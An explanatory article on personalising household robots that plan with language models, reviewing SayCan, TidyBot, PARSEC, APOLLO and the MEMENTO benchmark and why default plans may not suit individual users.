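# Personalising robots whose plans come from web-trained language models

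## How a language model plans for a robot, and why the plan may not suit the person

Personalising a robot means changing its behaviour so that it does a task the way a particular person wants. Household robots need this when they get their plans from a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text, much of it from the web, to predict which words are likely to come next. The model holds a lot of information about how people set tables, store food and clean up spills, and engineers use it to turn a request into a series of robot actions. The plan usually makes sense to people in general, but the person who made the request may want something else.

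Research on how people interact with these robots is still at an early stage. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots driven by language models and found the work largely exploratory, with widely varying set-ups and measures.

### From an instruction to a list of skills

Suppose someone says "Tidy the table" to a kitchen robot, and the table holds a mug, an apple and a newspaper. The robot has a set of ready-made actions, called skills, each with a short name such as "pick up the mug" or "go to the cupboard". A language model planner takes the instruction and a description of the scene and produces a sequence of skills. In this sequence, the robot finds the mug, picks it up, goes to the cupboard and puts the mug down there, then takes the apple to the fruit bowl and the newspaper to the recycling. Separate control software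 turns each skill into movements of the wheels, arm and gripper. If the planner has no information about the user, the sequence is its default plan.

Some planners write program code instead of a list of skills, and *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) uses this distinction to classify work in the field. Some newer robots skip the written plan and turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement.

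The scoring that many later planners built on comes from SayCan, a system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, developed at Google and Everyday Robots. Their starting point was that a language model, given a spilled drink, may well suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have. So they stopped the model from writing freely and used it to score a fixed list of skills:

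score of a skill = p(the skill is the right next step, given the instruction and the steps so far) × p(the skill succeeds, given the current scene)

The language model supplies the left-hand probability, and a value function supplies the right-hand one. The team trained this value function, a neural network, by reinforcement learning to estimate whether a skill will work from where the robot is. Multiplying the two probabilities makes sense if a failed skill makes no progress. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, the system adds that skill's name to the steps so far, and the scoring repeats until "done" has the highest score.

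To use invented numbers, "Put the mug in the cupboard" might score 0.5 for fitting the instruction and 0.8 for likely success, which multiplied together give 0.40. "Put the mug beside the kettle" might score 0.2 and 0.9, which give 0.18. The robot therefore chooses the cupboard, even in the home of someone who has kept the mug beside the kettle for twenty years, because neither score depends on who the user is.

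The plan can reflect a user's taste only if the instruction conveys it, as one request in SayCan's test set does: "My favorite drink is redbull, bring one". Otherwise, the model relies on general knowledge. When asked for a drink and a snack after a workout, the robot brought water and an apple, which is a reasonable choice but wrong for someone who wanted the soda.

The evaluation of SayCan could not show whether a plan suited the person who gave the instruction. Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions and counted a plan as a success if two out of three human raters agreed that it could achieve the instruction. By that standard, SayCan planned correctly 84 percent of the time in a mock kitchen and carried out the task 74 percent of the time. The raters were outsiders who judged the plan against the wording of the instruction, so any valid plan would pass, even if the speaker had a different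 one in mind. A weaker language model planned correctly only 70 percent of the time, and today's models are far stronger than either. But a stronger model improves the estimate of what fits the instruction without adding a term for the user.

### What a default plan costs the user

To speak precisely about the mismatch it helps to have a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much a given person wants them. Write R_u for the reward function of user u. The robot usually does not have it. A preference, meaning one person's ranking of acceptable ways to do a task, is a part of it. If p₀ is the default plan, the user's loss from that plan is

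L_u = (the highest R_u(p) of any feasible plan p) − R_u(p₀)

where a feasible plan is one that the robot can actually carry out. The loss is zero when nothing feasible would have suited the user better, and it can never be negative as long as the default plan is itself feasible. Since the scale of R_u is arbitrary, the formula compares plans for one person; it does not tell us whether one user loses more than another.

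*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) gives such a function for arranging household objects. It is a weighted sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1, for how well items fit the layout of the room, how easy the often-used ones are to reach, whether items that belong together are placed together, and whether items are where most people would expect them. The weights vary from user to user. The language model GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind the last score, and a default plan draws mainly on this kind of knowledge about where people expect things to be.

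In the same study, 63 participants dragged identical sets of objects into places in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. The average overlap between two people's layouts was 0.27 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), or roughly four objects in ten in the same place. Living rooms overlapped less than kitchens. Layout, convenience and grouping each predicted how satisfied people were with the result, but putting things where others would expect them was not a statistically significant predictor. This casts some doubt on the hope that a sensible arrangement will satisfy people, though common sense may still matter, because an expected place is often a convenient one too and the scores overlap.

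A dropped cup is a different kind of problem, because the plan may have been exactly what the user wanted and the gripper failed. L_u does not include failures in carrying out the plan. Some planning errors are also separate from personalisation. SayCan sometimes stopped after fetching one of two objects, and such a plan has a high L_u for practically everyone. Personalisation deals with the problems that remain when most people would accept the plan.

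Ordinary success rates can hide failures to follow constraints that the task description leaves vague or unstated. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of general AI agents (not robots), compared full task descriptions with versions that blurred or omitted a constraint. With the altered versions, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the constraint fell by 73 points.

### Where the mismatch may come from

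Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One reason the plan may not suit the person is that the model learns from the pooled text of millions of people with different habits, and gives the most probability to whatever is common. There are good measurements of this at the level of whole societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four recent models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second closest.

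However, when no society was named, the models' answers were not especially close to what Americans told the survey, and "the average person" only loosely describes what a default represents. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 American crowdworkers and to six models that are now old. On 21 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. For instance, three-quarters of the people paid 11 percent more to buy a fruit basket at a farmers' market, which most of the models rarely did. These findings don't cover household preferences such as where to put mugs. Pooling plausibly also flattens the differences between two neighbours, but neither study tested this.

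A second possible reason is that what people write doesn't fully reflect what they do, because they leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Linguists call this reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied it in the captions used to train vision-language models, which handle images as well as text. They estimated that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION, a web-scale collection, actually express a spatial relation such as "left of". More data and bigger models did not make up for the omission, but captions from annotators explicitly told to include such details did help. It is conjecture, but household habits are probably underreported in the same way, since hardly anyone posts about which shelf they keep their tea towels on.

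A plan may not suit the person when the instruction leaves a choice open. If there are two mugs on the counter and the user says "a mug", the sentence doesn't specify which one. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with a clear version and an ambiguous one. It separates gaps that common sense can fill, such as washing the vegetables before making a salad, from gaps that only the user can fill, such as the choice between a ceramic and a glass mug. The second kind makes up 42 percent of the pairs, but the designers chose that share, so it doesn't measure how often real owners speak this way. One remedy is to keep the user's answer from an earlier occasion. *CarryOn* (2026), a planner with a stored user profile, receives only "Make me a sandwich" after the user has stated a preference in a previous conversation.

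The remaining cause is later training. After a language model has learned from web text, developers commonly collect human ratings of its answers and adjust it towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the standard result that, at the optimum, each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here the reward is the answer's score, and β grows as the penalty weakens.

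Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and 60 percent of raters prefer one of them. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, so the odds in favour of the preferred answer after training are 1.5^β to 1. With β = 1, the language model gives that answer 60 percent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 5 it gives that answer 88 percent of the time, and with β = 10, 98 percent. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same over-representation of the majority.

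In experiments, Dierking and colleagues also trained three models towards one side of cultural disagreements such as individualism against collectivism. The favoured side soon dominated the models' answers to neutral questions. More worrying for personalisation, the models got worse at giving the other side's answer even when explicitly told to. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas deployed models learn from a mixture of objectives. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that narrowing is not guaranteed, and that some models on some data give more varied answers than humans do. Training can therefore narrow a model's answers, but the size of the effect in any particular robot is unknown.

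*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) provides the closest evidence from robotics. It tested ten vision-language models used in the field, most of them small, on thousands of synthetic household scenes with several defensible actions. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman sits crying, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. By default, the models tended to favour safety and people's routines over privacy. They selected a fitting action 65 to 80 percent of the time when the prompt asked for a value that matched their default choice, but only 13 to 25 percent of the time when the value conflicted with it. Random picking would have scored about 20 percent. Further training on the same kind of task raised one model's score in the conflicting cases from 18 to 78 percent, so the weakness can be corrected. The experiment does not show where the defaults came from, and none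 of the other work traces a plan that a user disliked back to its cause, so we can only guess how much each cause contributes in a real home.

### Aggregated or individual preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers of language models in general should stop merging people's preferences entirely. She writes that merged preferences serve an "average user" who may not exist. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, training produces a direct model that does not suit the 40 percent. Someone in the minority on length, formality and style is badly served on all three. She also cites Arrow's theorem, proved in 1950, that no method of combining rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions together. She concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not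 carry over directly, and concludes only that every way of merging preferences favours some values over others.

When a robot puts things away, a planner that selects the most common place for each item suits the largest group of people, though not those who keep the item elsewhere. The claim that the plan suits nobody would apply if the planner instead averaged the locations, for example by choosing a point between "beside the kettle" and "in the cupboard".

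The best reply to Gârbacea is that defaults save effort and shared standards matter. Few people want to tell a robot where every fork goes. In *LLM-GROP* (2025), a robot set tables using a language model's common sense about where cutlery goes, and users rated the results above those of existing rearrangement methods. Every question or demonstration takes effort from the user, so personalisation is worthwhile only when the part of L_u it recovers outweighs that effort. Shared standards also make behaviour possible to audit, and in a home they let a guest or carer find the plates.

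Gârbacea answers that satisfied users have nothing to compare their service with, and that the majority's satisfaction hides the experience of everyone else. Her proposal on standards is "bounded personalization", which lets style and emphasis vary but keeps safety, accuracy and anything that could harm other people the same for everyone. That boundary is harder to draw in a kitchen than in a chat window, because arranging a shared cupboard to suit one person imposes that person's preferences on the other. But the case for defaults is mostly an argument against robots that must be taught from scratch, and has little force against one that starts with the common arrangement and changes it on request. Dierking and colleagues also consider a narrow default useful as long as the user can override it.

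### Ten objects

Suppose the robot puts away ten objects, each in its most common place by default, and that this place suits the user with probability 0.6, independently for each object. On average, six objects end up where the user wants them. The probability that all ten do is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent, and the probability that at least eight do is about 17 percent. To get the whole room right half the time, the robot would need each placement to be right with probability 0.93.

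The 0.6 is an assumption, although the paper on TidyBot, a tidying robot, reports how often default placements are right. Independence is also an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one, because tastes cluster. If 60 percent of users followed the common pattern in everything and the others in nothing, the average would still be six objects placed correctly, but the whole room would be right for 60 percent of users. How much the errors matter depends on R_u. A user who doesn't mind moving four things loses a minute, but a single misplaced object can cause much more trouble for a blind user who finds things by remembering where they are.

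## TidyBot: learning where things go from a few examples

TidyBot is a wheeled robot with one arm that picks things up off the floor and puts them where its user wants them. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (*TidyBot*, 2023) built it to find out whether a language model could work out a person's tidying habits from a handful of examples. Without any examples, the model chose the place the user wanted for fewer than half of the objects in their test.

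### Borrowing from other users

Some earlier tidying robots needed the user to name a place for every object, which is tedious. Others followed general rules averaged over many people, for instance from Housekeep, a dataset of where people think household objects belong. Researchers who wanted to personalise tidying mostly relied on the choices of other users.

*Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015) applies the method online shops use for recommendations. It predicts how much a user wants two objects kept together, based on how that user has arranged other things and how other people have arranged the same pair. It works with pairs because shelves and containers differ between homes.

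*My House, My Rules* (2021) describes NeatNet, a neural network that takes scenes a user has arranged and produces a compact code for that user's tidying style. It then uses the code to predict where the user would put other objects. When users scored arrangements of a new scene, NeatNet's layouts averaged 9.7, and layouts from another user chosen at random averaged 5.9. Layouts that put every object at its mean position scored 2.2, so averaging locations can produce a layout that suits hardly anyone.

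Both methods depend on a collection of other people's arrangements, which is expensive to gather. If the collection is small, what is learned from it may not apply to new homes. TidyBot instead relies on the general knowledge already in a language model.

### From four garments to one rule

The user starts by typing a few example placements. In Wu and colleagues' example, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The software converts these placements into Python-style code, with a list of objects, a list of receptacles (places where things can go) and one command per example, such as `pick_and_place("yellow shirt", "drawer")`. The code ends with the start of a comment, "Summary", which the language model completes with the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet.

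The prompt is written as code because language models are trained on a lot of code and other software can easily read the answer. It also includes a few worked examples of good summaries, which are the same for every user.

On the robot, the language model next extracts the categories from the summary, here light-coloured and dark-coloured clothing. CLIP, an image classifier that picks the phrase from a list that best matches a picture, uses only these categories as labels. An overhead camera finds the nearest object on the floor, the robot drives up to it and takes a close-up, and CLIP labels it. The rule for that label determines the receptacle. A second summary, made in the same way from separate examples, determines whether the robot places the object carefully or tosses it in. The robot repeats this until the floor is clear.

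If the new objects already have names, the language model can place them without a camera. It receives the summary, the names and the receptacles, and completes the commands. Given black socks, a white shirt, navy socks and a beige shirt, it sends the dark items to the closet and the light ones to the drawer. The prompt no longer includes the original examples, so all the model has about this user is the one-sentence summary, which the user can also read.

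### How often the placements were right

To test the method, Wu and colleagues wrote a text-only rearrangement task, in which a robot must put each object in its proper place. It has 96 scenarios, divided equally between living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles, and each receptacle has two example placements and two further objects to test the model on, for a total of 672 test placements. Most scenarios sort things by category, with clothes in one place and toys in another. Some sort by material or by function (winter clothes apart from summer clothes), or separate one kind of thing, such as shirts, from the rest of its category.

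The language model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from 2022. The comparison also included simpler methods that put each new object in the same place as the most similar example.

| Method | Test objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Language model with no preferences (the default plan) | 45.6% |
| Most similar example, using WordNet, a hand-built map of word meanings | 67.5% |
| Most similar example, using the text model RoBERTa | 77.8% |
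| Language model with the raw examples | 78.5% |
| Most similar example, using CLIP's text comparison | 83.7% |
| Language model with its own summary | 91.2% |
| Language model with a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Each scenario has 3.5 receptacles on average, so random guessing would get roughly 30 percent right. PaLM 540B, a very large Google model of the time, reached only 49.6 percent using common sense alone, without the user's preferences. As with SayCan, a stronger model would still have no information about the user.

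The scenarios cover a deliberately wide range of preferences, including some that common sense would never suggest. A set built around more ordinary habits would have given a figure higher than 45.6 percent, so this figure is not an estimate of the share of default placements that suit real owners.

The gain from personalisation is still large. If placements are independent, as in the earlier calculation with ten objects, a system that places each object correctly 45.6 percent of the time gets all ten right about once in 2,600 attempts. At 91.2 percent, it gets all ten right in about 40 percent of attempts.

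### Why summarising helped

The summary contains nothing about the user that the examples don't, yet it raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. Wu and colleagues found that, given only the raw examples, the model tended to choose sensible places that didn't fit the user. In the clothes example, it put the black and navy socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet, just as it had with no examples. It defaulted to the common habit of sorting by type of garment, even though the examples were sorted by colour.

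Writing a summary makes the model identify what the examples have in common before it places new objects. Once the prompt contains a rule about dark clothes, the black socks are easy to place. Methods that look for the most similar example probably go wrong because black socks are more similar to white socks than to a black shirt, and this user keeps black and white socks apart.

The breakdown by type of rule fits this explanation. Summarising helped most when the scenario sorted objects by function, where accuracy rose from 75.7 to 93.9 percent. It rose from 80.1 to 91.0 percent when the scenario sorted by plain category, which is closest to how the model sorts by default. Part of the benefit may be more general, because language models of that period often did better when they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Many current models do this without being told to, so the gap between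 raw examples and summaries could well be smaller today.

A summary helps with new objects only if it generalises, and weaker models often listed the example objects again instead. One older version of GPT-3 placed 84.1 percent of the example objects correctly but only 75.7 percent of the new ones. The text-davinci-003 model sometimes made the same mistake, or merged receptacles that the user kept separate, turning a top drawer and a bottom drawer into "drawers". Replacing its summaries with human ones reduced the error rate from 8.8 to 2.5 percent, so most of its mistakes came from writing the rule rather than applying it.

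The summaries also helped the robot recognise objects, because telling clothing from fruit is much easier than picking out one garment from a long list. CLIP recognised 95.5 percent of objects in 222 close-ups when it chose between the few categories in the summary. Its accuracy fell to 70.7 percent when the labels were the names of all the objects in the scenario, and to 52.3 percent when they were the names from every scenario.

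### The survey and the robot trials

Wu and colleagues also surveyed 40 people from their own institutions. Each participant saw 24 scenarios, which showed the example placements and two ways of putting away the new objects, one from the summary method and one from CLIP's text comparison. Participants judged which fitted the examples better. They preferred the summary method in 46.9 percent of cases and CLIP in 19.1 percent, and rated the two equal in the rest. Some ties were automatic because the two methods produced identical placements.

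These people judged fit against preferences the researchers had given them, not their own. Their choices matched the benchmark's answer key 82 percent of the time, which is good evidence that the key makes sense. However, the survey didn't test whether someone who typed in their own examples would be happy with the result, or whether four to ten examples are enough to describe how a real person tidies.

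In the physical trials, the robot cleaned up eight scenarios of ten objects three times each. It put 85.0 percent of the 240 objects in the correct receptacle and took 15 to 20 seconds per object. Under one rule listed on Wu and colleagues' project page, the robot put light clothing in a seagrass laundry basket and dark clothing in a white one. Another rule was to toss cans into the recycling bin.

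The 85 percent is the product of three success rates. The overhead camera located 92.5 percent of the objects, CLIP classified 95.5 percent of those correctly, and the arm carried out the chosen movement for 96.2 percent. Given the predicted category, the language model always chose the right receptacle, so all the failures came from locating, classifying or moving objects. But the test covered only eight scenarios, and the set-up made the task easier. The robot had cameras on the ceiling and markers on its body, and the researchers had entered the positions of the receptacles by hand.

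### Attempts with newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the whole comparison with current models, and the partial reruns are narrower in scope. In *From Templates to Natural Language*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) gave open-weight models the human-written instructions from TidyBot's benchmark. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.82 on new objects, and 0.95 after further training on a different task, arranging coloured shapes on a grid. Several other models scored zero, perhaps more because of how they formatted their answers than because they misunderstood tidying. The experiment tested whether a model can follow a rule that a person has already written, but not whether it can do the harder step of finding the rule.

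In *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a different method with GPT-4V, a later model that also handles images. They treated the example placements as part of the room's existing layout and had the model infer each receptacle's purpose from what was already in it. This scored 91.4 percent, against 90.7 percent for TidyBot when every object counts equally. The small difference is hard to interpret because both the model and the method had changed.

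They made the change because collecting examples is tedious and a furnished room already shows a lot about its owner. If there are cups on a trunk in the living room, the owner probably uses the trunk as a table. A robot that can make such inferences needs less typing from the user.

### PARSEC: learning from the shelves themselves

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, pursued this idea with data from real people. They hired online workers to arrange household objects on screen in pantries, bathroom cabinets, dressers, fridges and display shelves. After they removed three workers who failed attention checks, 72 remained. Each had arranged six different sets of objects in one of these settings.

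People were less consistent than TidyBot's scenarios assume. In a comparison of fridges, users' arrangements varied more than arrangements generated from fixed rules, both for the same user and between users. In one example, a user has put the peanut butter on different shelves in the past but now wants it beside the bread with the other sandwich ingredients. A rule that ties peanut butter to one shelf would miss this preference.

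The resulting rearrangement task, PARSEC, contains about 110,000 cases. In each case, the robot has a user's earlier arrangements and a new one with some or all of the objects removed. It must put the missing objects back where the user had them. The user writes no instructions, so the robot has to rely on the earlier arrangements and any objects still on the shelves.

Ramachandruni and Chernova's planner, ContextSortLM, extends TidyBot's method in three steps. First, a language model writes separate rules for each earlier arrangement. A second call to the model then merges these rules into one structured record. The record gives priority to what belongs together and can list several acceptable places for the same kind of object. Finally, the software writes out what is currently on the shelves as pick-and-place commands, adds the record, and has the model continue with commands for the objects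 still to be placed.

ContextSortLM put 59 percent of objects on the surface the user had chosen. With the same language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, TidyBot's method managed 44 percent. It had scored 91.2 percent on its own benchmark, although the two tests differ in several ways. TidyBot's method takes only one example arrangement, so it was given one of the earlier arrangements at random, and it ignores what is already on the shelves. APRICOT, a system that normally asks the user questions, scored 53 percent with the questions switched off. Like ContextSortLM, it used both the earlier arrangements and what was already on the shelves, but it condensed the earlier arrangements into a plain text description. Its six-point gap to ContextSortLM is therefore better evidence that ContextSortLM's structured record helps than TidyBot's larger gap is.

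Collaborative filtering and NeatNet, which learn from other users, did worst. Both scored 28 percent in settings they had trained on. NeatNet had little training data for each setting, the same weakness that had led to the use of language models.

A robot can also learn a user's preferences from a questionnaire. Fashae and colleagues used people's answers to set the four weights in their reward function, and a planner searched for the arrangement with the highest score. For four selected participants, the planner put between 40 and 90 percent of objects where the person had, and it did better in the kitchen than in the living room. Four people are too few for a comparison with PARSEC, but the results of both varied a lot between users.

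Matching the user's exact surface is a strict standard, since somebody with two identical shelves may not care which one holds the mugs. So Ramachandruni and Chernova had 108 online raters look at a user's earlier arrangements and rank four planners' proposals for 36 cases, chosen because all four planners had given different answers. The raters could also mark proposals that matched the user's preferences perfectly.

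In settings with several kinds of surface, such as a fridge with shelves and door racks, 61 percent of raters judged ContextSortLM's proposal a perfect match, compared with 7 percent for APRICOT without questions, which tended to pile similar things together. Where all the surfaces were alike, APRICOT was slightly ahead, by 45 to 41 percent for surfaces in a single column and 43 to 38 percent for a grid. The rankings showed few statistically significant differences. People seem to accept a fair amount of variation, as long as nothing unsuitable is put in a special place such as the vegetable drawer.

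As in the TidyBot survey, though, the raters were judging somebody else's preferences, and some complained that they couldn't tell what the user wanted. The workers who had arranged the shelves never saw the proposals.

ContextSortLM also had trouble on crowded shelves, where it relied too heavily on its record of the user and sometimes grouped things that didn't belong together. The planner may also mistake a stray object's location for a preference, for example if someone once left a coffee mug in the fridge.

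### APOLLO: a small model that can leave things alone

All of these planners treat every object in front of them as needing a place, but a user may want some things left out. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, give the robot the option of leaving an object alone. Their system, APOLLO, is also designed to avoid calling a large language model for every decision, because such calls are slow and can send details of someone's home to an outside company.

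Most of the work falls to a small model that runs on an ordinary processor. APOLLO trains a new one for each user and room, using only that user's earlier arrangements. It takes a few objects out of an old arrangement, and the model learns to put them back. During training the model learns a vector, a list of 32 numbers, for every object and every surface. To decide where object x should go, it gives each surface s a score:

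score(x, s) = E(x) · v(s) + b(s)

E(x) is the object's vector, and b(s) reflects how readily this user puts things on the surface in general. The vector v(s) combines the surface's own vector with the average vector of whatever is on it now and a weighted summary of the whole room. The dot multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives a high value when they are similar. If a user usually keeps mugs with the tea, the vectors for mugs and tea will tend to become similar in training, so a shelf that currently holds tea will score well for a mug. "Unplaced" counts as one more surface, so leaving the object alone is scored like any other option.

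APOLLO then converts the scores into probabilities. If the best option leads the second best by less than a set margin (0.15 for PARSEC), APOLLO passes the object to a language model, using ContextSortLM's prompts. For example, if a mug had hypothetical probabilities of 0.60 for the cupboard and 0.25 for the shelf, APOLLO would choose the cupboard without consulting the language model. If the probabilities were 0.40 and 0.35, the language model would decide.

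On PARSEC, where no objects should stay unplaced, APOLLO placed 61 percent correctly and consulted the language model for 23 percent of objects. Collin and Ayub estimate that this made it about four times as fast as ContextSortLM. The small model alone reached 59 percent, the same as ContextSortLM. That is impressive for a model trained on a few arrangements by one person, but ContextSortLM used the old version of GPT-4 and might do better with a current model. The margin was also tuned on stored predictions, so APOLLO's two-point gain may be slightly overstated.

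To test whether a robot can leave the right things alone, Collin and Ayub created a second rearrangement task, APOR, with whole rooms and several pieces of furniture. It covers 30 imaginary users with ten styles of organising, from one who fills every surface to one who keeps everything within easy reach. The results are shares of correct decisions, averaged over the ten styles:

| Planner | All objects | Objects that need a place | Objects to leave alone |
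|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| APOLLO's small model alone | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| APOLLO | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Combining the two models makes some sense, because the language model is better at finding places and the small model is better at leaving things alone. But all of these scores are low. On average, about 30 percent of the objects in this test should stay where they are, based on the shares that Collin and Ayub give for each style. A robot that never moved anything would therefore score roughly 0.30 overall, which is better than ContextSortLM and not very far behind APOLLO. For the most selective style, in which 72 percent of objects should stay unplaced, APOLLO scored 0.77.

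The speed advantage also shrank, to a factor of 1.8, because the small model had low confidence about more than half of the objects. In the one-third of rooms with the most complex furniture, APOLLO left the right things alone only 38 percent of the time, compared with about half in simpler rooms. Misplaced objects in the starting scene made little difference.

APOR's users are also simulated by a language model. Gemma, Google's open-weight model, played each of the 30 characters and arranged their rooms. Collin and Ayub then randomly reduced the number of unplaced objects, because the model had left out too many for some styles. They caution that the result isn't validated data on human preferences, and they haven't yet tried APOLLO with real users or on a robot in a home.

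## MEMENTO: planners that overlook what they were told about the user

TidyBot's language model sometimes followed common habits even when its prompt included the user's own examples. In a home, the relevant fact may be harder to use because the user may have mentioned it weeks ago, while the robot was doing another job. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MEMENTO, a rearrangement task that measures whether planners use such facts later. GPT-4o did best of the six models tested, but even its success rate fell when it had to rely on earlier conversations. When a task required two remembered facts, the other five models failed most of the time.

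### One goal, two instructions

MEMENTO gives the planner the same task twice. The first time, the user gives a full instruction and adds a personal fact. For example, the user asks for the cup on the kitchen table, describes it as a white mug with a fancy handle, and says "That mug is my coffee mug". The planner can do the task from these words alone. The software then saves the instruction and a full record of the attempt, including the planner's written reasoning, the skills it called and what it observed after each one.

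The second time, the room and the goal are the same, but the user asks only for the coffee mug. The planner now needs the saved record to identify the mug. Since only the instruction has changed, the drop in success shows how much worse the planner does when it has to rely on memory.

To make lucky guesses less likely, Kwon and colleagues placed distractors near the target objects. A distractor is an object of the same type that looks different, such as a red cup next to the blue one the user wants. Planners without any memory did badly on the vague instructions, so the tasks require memory.

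The test has 438 episodes in 12 simulated scenes and uses a simulated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. In 201 episodes the planner gets full instructions, and another 201 repeat those tasks with vague instructions. The remaining 36 each join two earlier tasks, so the planner needs two memories. Before a vague task, the software finds the five earlier instructions from the same home most similar to the new one and puts their records in the prompt. If the right record is missing, the software replaces one of the five with it.

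### How far success fell

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each planner completed in full.

| Model | Full instructions | One memory needed | Two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 85.1 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 91.0 | 67.2 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.0 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 35.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.2 | 27.4 | 5.6 |

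Kwon and colleagues conclude from the last column that planners have trouble coordinating several memories, but most of the extra drop for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may come from the tasks being longer. A task with two memories is twice as much work, and the planner has to get both halves right. If the halves were independent, GPT-4o's 85.1 percent on single-memory tasks would give 0.851², or about 72 percent, on two-memory tasks. That is 26 of the 36 tasks, and it completed 23. The same calculation gives about 15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed 12. Differences of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

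Other results are better evidence of a coordination problem. Llama-3.1-70B completed 3 of the 36 double tasks, compared with the 16 expected from the calculation. In a further test with 41 tasks that needed three memories, GPT-4o completed 22 percent, compared with an expected 62 percent.

The records contained enough information to complete the tasks. Four undergraduates tried 20 of the tasks through a text interface, using the same five records that the planners received, and completed all of them, including tasks that GPT-4o had failed.

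### Personal objects and routines

Some of the vague instructions refer to a personal object, such as a cup or a graduation gift from a grandmother. Others refer to a routine, such as "my remote work setup", which involves putting particular objects in particular places, sometimes in a set order. When a task required one memory, every model's performance dropped a little for personal objects and much more for routines. The two kinds of task require about the same number of placements, so length doesn't explain the difference.

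Part of the reason may be that common sense often seems enough to fill in a routine. In one case, the user wanted a room set up for playtime. According to the record, this user keeps the toys on a bench, but the planner put them on the table in the TV room, a more usual place. Kwon and colleagues found this fallback on common sense by reading individual cases and did not count how often it happened.

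The same fallback can also succeed. When asked for an "afternoon refresh setup", the planner chose a jug and a cup on the grounds that refreshment calls for them, without referring to the record. This user happened to want exactly those things. The success rates therefore include some default plans that happened to suit the user. A planner tested only on people with ordinary habits could score well while making little use of its memory.

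GPT-4o's success rate fell from 90.0 to 73.3 percent when requests were made indirect. For 30 tasks, Kwon and colleagues replaced phrases such as "my afternoon tea time routine" with hints, for example by having the user mention tea and ask for things "as I like them".

### Why more memories did not help

Every model succeeded less often as the prompt included more records from the user's history, for both objects and routines, even though the right record was always there. The planners also seemed to rely more on common sense, especially for routines.

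Kwon and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they could not find the relevant fact in such a long prompt. They gave models the same records but asked them only to identify the fact that the instruction required. GPT-4o identified it 98 percent of the time with five records and 96 percent with twenty. Qwen-2.5-72B did so 94 and 83 percent of the time, respectively. GPT-4o could therefore usually find the fact when asked, but it did not always apply it when choosing skills.

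The prompt may partly explain these failures. The version that Kwon and colleagues published has instructions for formatting answers, exploring rooms and avoiding repeated mistakes. It includes the records as examples, with no instruction to look in them for the user's preferences. A person given old work logs without being told why might overlook the same details.

Shortening the records did not solve the problem either. In a test on 30 tasks, GPT-4o scored 83.3 percent with either full records or summaries, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.3 percent with full records to 43.3 percent with summaries. When the records contained only the earlier instructions, GPT-4o fell to 50.0 percent. The planners also seem to have used the step-by-step logs to work out how to carry out a task, and small models seem to have relied on them most. Summarising lost less information in TidyBot, because its examples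 were just lists of objects and places.

### A separate user profile

Kwon and colleagues therefore kept the full records as examples and stored the personal facts separately in a user profile. The profile is a graph, a set of items joined by links. The user is at the top and is linked to named facts, such as "living room play setup". Each fact is linked to the objects and places it involves. For routines, further links show the order of the steps.

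When the user says something new, a language model decides whether it adds a fact or changes an existing one. Before the next task, the software looks up the most relevant facts, and the language model rewrites them as ordinary sentences for the planner. In one example, those sentences would include the fact that James keeps a toy vehicle on the living room couch so that it's easy to find.

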